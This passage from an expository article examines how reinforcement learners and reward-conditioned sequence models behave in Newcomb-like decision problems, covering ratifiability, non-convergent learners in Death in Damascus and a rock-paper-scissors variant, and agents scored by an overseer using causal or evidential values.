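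Requiring ratifiability can lower the average payoff by much more than 5. In another of their examples, action 1 always pays 1 more than action 2, but both lose 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of action 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and averages about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes action 1 and averages −24.

The theorem about Newcomb's problem covers only learners whose policies converge. A short calculation that isn't in the paper shows why this matters. Imagine a learner that values each action by its average reward so far and explores more and more rarely. It has always one-boxed, with an average just under 10, when it tries both boxes for the first time and gets 15. It now prefers two-boxing, but the predictor knows this, so each further round of two-boxing pays 5. After two such rounds, the average for two-boxing is 25/3, or about 8.3, and the learner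 returns to one-boxing. Each later experiment also leads to only a round or two of further two-boxing. The learner's policy never converges because it keeps switching, yet the share of rounds in which it one-boxes can approach 100%. Bell and colleagues' conditions on long-run frequencies permit this. A learner that starts out two-boxing continues to prefer it, because the box is empty when it experiments with one-boxing.

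### Learners that never settle

If T and R change continuously with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner, which takes its favourite action except for occasional random ones, never chooses the cities with equal probability, so its policy can't converge. A softmax learner, which gives higher-rated actions higher probabilities, often can converge if it reduces its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never converge, because their updates push them away from the only ratifiable policy when they are near it.

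An easier example to follow is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner does.

| Learner's policy | Value of rock | Value of paper | Value of scissors | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | **1** | −10 | 0 |
| Rock 90%, others 5% each | −0.45 | **0.40** | −8.95 | −0.83 |
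| One third each | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

A learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper does better and moves to paper. Then scissors does better, and then rock again. In five runs with an ε-greedy learner, the preferred action kept changing, and each cycle took longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither ε-greedy nor slowly cooling softmax learners converge here, but they have no proof. Failing to converge may be no loss, because the only ratifiable policy, the even mix, has the lowest average reward of any policy. A policy's average reward is −9 times the sum of the pairwise products of its action probabilities, which is −3 for the even mix and 0 for always playing rock.

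### Which decision theory does a trained agent follow?

A value-based learner seems to follow evidential decision theory, because it rates an action by the rewards that have followed it. But in Bell and colleagues' Newcomb problem, its policy can converge only to the causal choice. The predictor knows the policy but, as with the agent that explored by tossing a coin, can't foresee the random draw that selects the action, so the draw is no evidence about what is in the box.

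If the predictor instead foresees each actual choice with 99% accuracy, the same learner will take one box. The learning rule hasn't changed, but the predictor can now foresee the random draw. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) likewise reports that basic learners settled on the action with the highest expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

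The learner's choice also depends on what it rates. If it tries whole policies and compares their average rewards, it one-boxes even when the predictor responds only to the policy, because always one-boxing scores 10 and always two-boxing scores 5. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and tests an agent that plans for the worst case among several possible models.

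Sequence models trained to predict and then conditioned on a high reward can also fail in a way that *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose that half the recorded players of a game open with a move that always wins if they follow it up correctly, but only 5% of them do. The other half open with a move that wins 50% of the time. A model conditioned on winning chooses the first opening with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, because its forecast reflects how often the recorded players won with each opening. But the model itself would win every time with the first opening, because conditioning on a win would also make it choose the correct follow-up.

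Finally, the reward may itself depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who computes the expected utility of what the agent did. Suppose the overseer sees which boxes the agent took but not what was in them, and awards the causal values, 501,000 points for two boxes and 500,000 for one. An agent that follows EDT will then take both boxes, because that earns the higher score. If the overseer awards the evidential values, an agent that follows CDT will take one. The agent's own theory can matter only if the score depends on something the overseer learns about the world, such as how much money is actually in the box.
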